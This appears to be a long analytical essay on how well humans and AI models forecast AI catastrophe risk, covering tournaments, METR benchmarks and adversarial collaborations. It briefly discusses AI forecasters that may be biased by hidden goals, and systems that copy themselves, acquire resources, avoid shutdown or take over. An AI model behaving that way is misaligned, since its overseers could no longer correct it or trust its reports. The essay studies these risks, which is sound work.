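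Matching superforecasters can justify only about as much trust in an AI system as superforecasters deserve, and their record is on short-term questions. The Metaculus tournaments are also limited to short-term questions, and the spring 2026 bots were scored on events that resolved between January and May. Many ForecastBench questions also come with long data series, and the market questions come with a market price, but a forecaster asked about the first catastrophe of its kind has neither.

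Performance on questions about AI is a closer test, and the results are discouraging. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a consistent pattern of underestimation over 18 months, with superforecasters further off than AI specialists. If AI systems share that weakness, matching superforecasters is a poor qualification for forecasting AI. It is harder to guess whether a catastrophe forecast would be too high or too low, because faster progress could bring better defences as well as more danger.

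### Shared errors and borrowed numbers

Four models are worth much less than four independent experts if they make the same mistakes. Write n for the number of forecasters and ρ for the correlation between their errors. If the errors are equally large, averaging the forecasts reduces error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four models with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent models, and a hundred count as only 1.25. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts about 2050, but models learn from much of the same text, and all four of AIRO's come from two companies. Models with a common origin can still disagree, however. Fable 5.1 gave a probability at least three times that of Opus 5.

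Giving a model different personas adds little diversity. In the ransomware test of *Scalable Delphi*, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists read the summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. To judge how uncertain a forecast is, an organiser should look at the first round and at the gap between models, because close agreement in the last round mostly reflects the procedure.

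Models may also repeat other people's numbers. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Human catastrophe has no such price, but a model searching the web can find the expert panel's 2%, the 25% chance of disaster given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, or perhaps even last week's AIRO figure. If the model repeated one of these, readers would mistake a copied estimate for independent support. Organisers can test for this by running the forecast with published estimates removed, and again with false ones inserted, to see how much the answer changes.

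When the question is about AI, a model's answers may also be biased in AI's favour. Training might have taught it to give reassuring answers because its developer preferred them, or left it with goals that public caution would obstruct. The many warnings in its training data could equally have led it to exaggerate the danger. AIRO's figures are higher than the human experts', so there is no obvious sign that they are biased towards reassurance, but the right number might be higher still. A partial check is to compare a model's accuracy on near-term questions about harm from AI with its accuracy on similar questions about other harms, though a model that does well on questions that will soon be scored could still be biased about 2050.

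In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that language models can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output, and that their decision logic is opaque. The warning was about models as a source of risk, but it matters as much when a model is estimating the risk. A written rationale helps only if it describes what produced the number. They also point out that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can list in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI, so a simulated panel can put a probability on every listed scenario and still miss the one that happens.

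### Why use them anyway

Human panels have many of the same faults. Experts read the same papers, copy well-known estimates and have careers that depend on the subject. Panels are also slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* puts a three-round Delphi study at three to four months, with specialists who may charge several hundred dollars an hour, so most risk models never get a full panel. AI systems can estimate hundreds of quantities and do it again the following week. When the CISPA researchers added ice measurements made after the original sea-level study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11–28%. Updating the human estimates would have meant reconvening the specialists.

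The strongest reason to use AI systems as forecasters is that organisers can run experiments on them that people would not tolerate. They can remove one piece of evidence, reword the question or reverse the order of the answers, and start each run with no memory of the last. Bouchard's complaint about the three AI scenarios went unresolved because nobody had tested a second version of the question. With models, that test would take an afternoon. Organisers could also ask for the probability of extinction both as a percentage and as "1 in X". If a model's two answers differ a thousandfold, as the public's did, there is little reason to rely on either.

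For now, an organiser should show model forecasts next to the human ones instead of averaging them. Each model forecast should include the model's name, the date, the exact question and the sources the model used. Where the models and the people differ widely, the organiser can look for a missing argument or, as with the ransom payments, a badly worded question.

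## Checking track records

Nobody can yet score a person's or an AI system's forecast for 2050, so readers who want to know whom to believe usually look at how a forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. This helps only if the scoring is fair, and careful scorers have reached opposite conclusions from similar evidence.

### What a fair score needs

HN Predictions' *The Ledger* lists 14,035 checkable forecasts from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, going back to 2008. Of the 5,807 graded so far, 41% came true without qualification. We can't judge from this whether the forum's users are good forecasters, because we don't know how hard the forecasts were. One of the successes is a post from 12 November 2026 saying that the AI company Anthropic would probably go public that month, which it did a week later. Another is "Bitcoin will crash in 2026", which doesn't specify how large a fall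 would count as a crash.

A scorer should start with every prediction a forecaster made in a defined source, such as one book or five years of posts, or with a random sample of those predictions. Forecasters and their admirers tend to remember the successes. Before looking up any outcomes, the scorer should write rules for what counts as a prediction, how late an event may be, and how to grade a forecast that is half right. It also helps if two people grade each forecast separately, without knowing who made it.

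To allow for difficulty, the scorer can compare the forecaster with a simple rule that anyone could have followed. The "no change" rule predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, or that an event will not happen. A trend rule predicts that recent growth will continue. For a quantity, such as a price or a test score, the comparison with "no change" is

relative error = |forecast − outcome| / |starting value − outcome|

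A figure below 1 means that the forecaster came closer than someone who had predicted no change.

Short records need a further correction, because a person with three predictions can easily get them all right by luck. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, describes a public database that uses AI to find and grade tens of thousands of predictions. It ranks people by the Wilson score, which is roughly the lowest long-run hit rate compatible with their record. At the usual 95% confidence level, someone with 9 hits out of 10 gets 60% and someone with 80 out of 100 gets 71%, so the second person ranks higher. Tabarrok, an economist who was surprised to come first, advises caution about the numbers because some of the statements the AI counts as predictions seem to be about current events. The Wilson score doesn't correct for that, or for forecasters who stick to safe predictions.

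### Two verdicts on the futurists

Critics of long-range arguments about AI often say that past futurists were nearly always wrong. To test this claim, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and he discussed the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). All three were famous for their science fiction, so Karnofsky wasn't picking people because their predictions had come true. Arb judged nearly half of the clear predictions by Asimov and Clarke correct, and far fewer of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this was a respectable record for predictions that were often casual, and no reason to dismiss more careful ones.

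The software engineer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion later that year, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one whose predictions could be checked had a poor record. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil a score of 7%, while Kurzweil had given himself 86% for his predictions about 2009. The two lists of predictions weren't identical, but much of a gap that large comes from who did the grading.

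Luu and Arb chose different people, and Luu also graded more strictly and thought Arb too generous with vague or easy predictions. Asimov's 1964 essay about the world of 2014 shows how much discretion a scorer has. He wrote that robots would "neither be common nor very good" but would exist. A lenient scorer would mark this correct, while a strict one would object that a robot was already working in a car factory in 1961, so a forecast of "no change" would have done just as well. Asimov also expected an experimental fusion power plant or two, which is correct only if a reactor that has never supplied electricity counts as a power plant.

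Karnofsky and Luu also examined the record for different purposes. Karnofsky was asking whether long-range prediction is hopeless, and a moderate hit rate is enough to show that it isn't. Luu was asking which methods work, and found that people who applied one big idea to every subject did worst, while those with detailed knowledge of a subject did better. Both conclusions could be right, and it would still be unclear whether today's arguments about AI are more like the predictions based on one big idea or those based on detailed knowledge.

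Larger studies suggest that accuracy also depends on the subject of the forecast. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright reported how a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 called very likely by the end of the century. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti had experts assess predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Overall accuracy was quite high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information were again more accurate than those about physical effects. "Futurists are usually wrong" is therefore too crude a base rate for a forecast about AI, though it may be more accurate for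 forecasts about the machines and factories that some arguments about AI also require.

### The 2022 tournament's first results

None of those futurists gave probabilities in the way a modern tournament requires. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's 169 participants had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

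| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the specialists' figures would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' figures do. But the outcomes weren't independent, since all four depended on language models improving faster than expected. If we treat them as a single surprise, the results favour the specialists by a factor of only two to four. Counting linked questions separately can make one good guess about the pace of AI look like overwhelming evidence of skill.

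On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. In all of these cases, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results alone don't show that specialists forecast better.

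Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the "no change" rule or a simple trend rule. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend rule.

This is less damning than it sounds, because the simple rules benefited from many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. For any catastrophe that has never happened, predicting "no change" is right every year until the catastrophe occurs, so losing to that rule on questions about rare disasters shows very little about forecasting skill.

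The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants estimated long-run risks differently. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions, several of them linked, are a noisy measure of skill, and the noise would hide a modest correlation. But so far the record doesn't support the claim that the best forecasters have shown the risk to be either low or high.

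### Forecasts of AI task length

Forecasters have since had several chances to correct their underestimates of AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of software task on which an AI agent succeeds 80% of the time. In spring 2026, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast the highest figure that any agent would reach by the end of the year. The best agent stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among specialists, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

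On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute said this was already within the range of the panel's predictions, with more than seven months of the year left. Because the question was about the highest figure reached, later results could raise the answer but not lower it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, the figure would pass the specialists' median in about two weeks and reach roughly 12 hours by the end of the year.

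METR's newest measurement appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, so medians of 3 to 4 hours are almost certainly much too low. But METR also added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the test, and METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A panel's organisers have to decide whether to grade a forecast about the old set of tasks on the new one, ideally before the new results come out.

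The exact number of hours is less certain than it looks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths rose by 28–47% once the analysis allowed for people's failed attempts, which would put the May figure at 4 hours or more, above all three of the panel's medians. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples aren't equally hard for AI, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend rule fitted to the early years could therefore overestimate progress, even though recent forecasters have underestimated it.

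Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has scored her own forecasts of the same benchmark. In January 2026, the best agent had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend implied that this length would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative, although the 95% range for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By August, AI progress in mathematics was also well ahead of her January predictions, while progress in planning events and making videos roughly matched them.

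Publishing the percentiles was good practice because it lets anyone check the forecast. One miss of this size is weak evidence of bias, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see outcomes land above the 80th percentile one time in five. The earlier miss implied by "again" in Cotra's title is stronger evidence of bias than the size of this one.

A third forecast became outdated even faster. In late 2025, the median LEAP specialist expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still off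 by five years, but each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so a scorer shouldn't read much into the exact score.

### The Millennium Prize question

Progress in mathematics also surprised LEAP's forecasters. In August and September 2025, the organisers asked them for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median specialist gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

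Whether the question resolves "yes" depends on how much AI must contribute and whether the Clay institute must have awarded the prize. According to one forecaster quoted in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), AI's contribution must be something "likely not producible without AI". Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards the money, and thought this made "yes" almost impossible for 2027 or 2030. If an award were required, the 2027 question would resolve "no" despite the proof, but the 2030 question could still resolve "yes". However, the question is about solving a problem and doesn't mention winning the prize. On that reading, the proof should count for both dates, provided the organisers judge that the mathematicians needed AI to find it.

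The 10% forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the 20% forecast 0.64. A quarter of the specialists had put the 2030 figure at 50% or more, which scores 0.25 or better, and another quarter had put it at 10% or less. Many of the forecasters who gave lower figures noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the median specialist's forecasts. But those are the chances that anyone would solve a problem, with or without AI. The median forecast was therefore about right for someone who expected AI to assist with every solution but not to make solutions more frequent.

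Events with a 10% probability do happen, and this one has the same cause as the Olympiad result and the benchmark scores. Counting it as an independent failure would repeat the mistake of multiplying the probabilities of the four tournament outcomes.

### When forecasters got AI right

Another group did much better over a single year. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. The table uses results that Epoch AI published with the organisers. The last column applies the formula above.

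| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
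| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but much less accurate on public opinion. It looks best on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where it was almost exact. Some starting values include scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added a few weeks after the survey opened, so early respondents had worked from lower figures. The starting revenue was also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that with a correct figure of $6.4 billion, even a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

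The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three linked decisions by one company are hardly a fair test, but the largest miss was on weapons, the question most relevant to arguments about catastrophe. Many respondents hadn't expected models to give non-experts meaningful help.

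People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what they mean for the world, including what AI does inside a real company. METR's November update showed a gap between measured skill and usefulness. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from benchmark scores the length of task on which models should succeed 80% of the time. Those lengths were 33 times as long as the ones in OpenAI's data on its own internal work and 41 times as long as the ones in Google's.

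### A million forecasts

The largest check of forecasts so far appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analysed about a million resolved questions from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects. According to the summary of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, the forecasts were highly calibrated, even early on, when information was scarce. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, was not surprised by the result.

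But good calibration overall can hide errors that cancel out. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events in elections. Anyone using a market price in an argument about a new technology should therefore consider lowering it a little. This finding may be compatible with forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI, perhaps because many technology questions are about whether a company will launch a product by some date, and launches are often late. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts were too optimistic in the same way. The average error across all technology questions is a poor guide to a field that is changing unusually fast.

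Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative, so *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) compares prediction markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts, including a University of Uppsala model that predicts deaths in armed conflict. The markets consistently scored better, except against sports betting odds, which are also market prices. Markets with more money in them were not systematically more accurate.

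So the study is good evidence that crowds can put sensible probabilities on ordinary events up to a few years ahead, but it provides little evidence about unprecedented events. Many of the million questions are related, such as separate contracts on the same election, and none extends to 2100.

### How far a good record carries

A good record justifies trusting a forecaster's next forecast if it is of the same kind, on a similar subject, over a similar period and in a similar range of probabilities. Someone who has repeatedly and accurately predicted AI benchmark scores a year ahead deserves extra weight on whether agents will manage month-long tasks by 2028. In a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, that record is relevant mainly to the first, that the technology will become possible. It is little help in judging whether people would notice and stop a power-seeking system, because no one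 has a record on that.

A consistent error can be useful too. Forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities in several surveys in a row, so an organiser has some reason to adjust a panel's capability forecasts towards faster progress. The organiser shouldn't apply the same correction to the panel's probability of catastrophe, because the errors were about how quickly test scores rise. No outcome so far shows whether the panel overestimates or underestimates the chance that those capabilities lead to harm.

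A good short-run record does not justify adopting the most accurate forecasters' estimate of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their long-run views, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would have changed the group's estimate very little and mostly made it look better supported than it was.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and may be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A "yes" would favour the specialists by a factor of nine, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, since both groups thought "no" was the likely answer.

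## Finding out why forecasters still disagree

Careful forecasters can argue for months and still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred. Since short-run accuracy hasn't shown who is right about the long run, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have tried to find the underlying questions on which the two sides disagree.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people took part, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 specialists. (The Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mistakenly swaps the 89 and the 80.) Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote their reasons and revised both in discussion with a team. The organisers rewarded accuracy, using reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, and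 gave prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that this design was meant to combine specialists' knowledge and superforecasters' skill to produce estimates both groups could accept. The groups did not reach such estimates. The table gives each group's median probabilities for events by 2100.

| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
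|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratios between the groups' extinction estimates are almost the same for both risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how easily anything could wipe out humanity. Recruitment may also have contributed, since about 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, among whom worry about extinction is common.

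Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some later blamed the format. One remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that arrived so late that the participant had forgotten the original reasoning. Another thought the arguments were too complicated for comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Many specialists missed the later debates because about half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

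Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people who are unlikely to be proved wrong soon may look mainly for evidence that supports what they already believe. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

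The people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. That made the tournament a poor way to settle their dispute, because if both groups expect the same events by 2030, they will learn little about who is right from what happens.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute's researchers then organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a later version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried group were all specialists.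 People in the effective altruism movement had recommended them, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

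Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap.

| Possible explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| People made too little effort, lacked ability or misunderstood each other | Moderate evidence against |
| The groups expected different events by 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
| The groups expected different events in the long run | Substantial evidence for |
| The groups had different general views of how the world works | Often connected with the disagreement about AI |

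Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The researchers also judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the worried group's first point about its own position was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left this important point out of their account of that position. Soares had made the same point in objecting to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. If the sceptics missed it, they may have understood their opponents less well than the researchers thought.

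This lack of change in beliefs is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Questions that would bring people closer

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would noticeably change someone's view of the main question. One of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

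An answer can have a high value of information for two people without bringing them any closer. Write a and b for the worried person's and the sceptic's current probabilities of catastrophe, a₁ and b₁ for their probabilities if the answer is "yes", and a₀ and b₀ for "no". Suppose they agree that "yes" has probability p, and the worried person's estimate stays higher either way. Then the expected gap is

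p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀) = a − b

This is exactly their current gap. A question can be expected to reduce that gap only if the two people disagree about how likely each answer is, or if some answer would make the sceptic more worried than the other person.

For example, suppose the worried person thinks METR has an 80% chance of finding these abilities, and puts the risk at 24% if it does and 4% if it doesn't, or 20% overall. The sceptic thinks METR has a 20% chance of finding them, and puts the risk at 0.5% if it does and 0.025% if it doesn't, or 0.12% overall. If METR finds nothing, the gap between their estimates drops from about 20 points to 4. If it finds the abilities, the gap grows to 23.5 points, even though the sceptic's estimate roughly quadruples. The sceptic should therefore expect the gap to shrink to about 8 points on average, while the worried person should expect it to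 stay close to 20.

The real participants' answers showed that the two groups wanted different evidence. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who would become more worried if they saw AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, or new technologies that could kill very large numbers of people. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its members would also become less worried if several more years of progress produced no system with the abilities in the METR question. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability would not have changed either group's estimate much.

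Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among people they trust would suggest that there was important new evidence. This crux is frustrating for researchers, though, because they can't tell from it what that evidence would be.

Several questions together might narrow the gap by much more than 5%, but their individual effects can't be added because the answers can be related. For example, an AI system that can copy itself is probably also more likely to seek power. The project didn't ask how people would react to combinations of answers.

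### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included human extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median probability of at least one such outcome in the next 1,000 years was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

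This suggests that many sceptics expected AI to become dangerous eventually. The worried group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. But the question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from each change. If the sceptics had spread their 30% perfectly evenly, they would have put about 2.3 percentage points before 2100, nearly 20 times the 0.12% they gave to existential catastrophe in that period. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, or to take forms that the narrower definition excludes, or both.

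Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century can't explain much of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the worried group and 90% among the sceptics. The groups differed over what would happen next. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

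Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed human ability in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These reasons do not fully explain why the sceptics' medians imply a gap of at least 350 years between AI outperforming people at nearly all cognitive work and AI taking over from them. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted more research on this gap.

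### Different starting points

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. For example, many large mammals disappeared as humans spread across the continents. This is again the problem of choosing a comparison class. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future.

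Readers of the project's summary disagreed about whether this last difference is one of worldview. One pointed out that the worried group might trust long arguments only when they are about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there are no past cases to cite, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help the worried side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good predictions.

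The second reader's explanation seems plausible, and it would mean that people's reliance on theory is weak evidence about their general habits of thought. We could test it by running the same project on a subject where the superforecasters expect dramatic change and the specialists don't. If the superforecasters then relied on long theoretical arguments, the difference would come from the position people were defending. Until someone does this, the correlation between people's estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats is better evidence of a general difference in outlook.

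### Catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress

Another way to locate a disagreement is to ask everyone for forecasts under the same assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median specialist's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

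| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030.

As with AIRO's conditional forecasts, we can't conclude that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to race recklessly or develop AI carefully. Rapid progress is 90% likely if they race and 10% likely if they are careful. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if they race and 1% if they are careful, whatever the speed of progress. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1% if progress is rapid and 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9% if it is slow. The risk looks almost five times higher with rapid progress, although speed has no effect on it in this example.

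The panel's written reasons suggest that speed matters to some extent. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. To find out how much of the increase the panellists attribute to speed itself, the organisers would have to ask a different question, such as how the risk would change if a technical breakthrough sped up AI and everything else stayed the same.

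The panel also forecast smaller disasters. The median specialist gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster was more pessimistic, at 70%. Someone who doubts that AI will kill a tenth of humanity may therefore still expect it to do serious harm, and disagree only about whether the harm could grow that large. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one that large occurred.

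### Why medians need not add up

Assuming rapid progress, the median specialist gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The 5-point difference may not be the panel's estimate for a catastrophe unrelated to AI, because the two medians may come from different people, as in this invented panel of three.

| Panelist | AI-related catastrophe | Any catastrophe | Any catastrophe minus AI-related |
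|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 15% | 14% |
| B | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 14% |

The first two medians match the real panel's, but the median of the differences is 14%, not 5%. The organisers should therefore subtract or divide each person's figures first and then take the median. The institute did this when it calculated the share of total risk that people attribute to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

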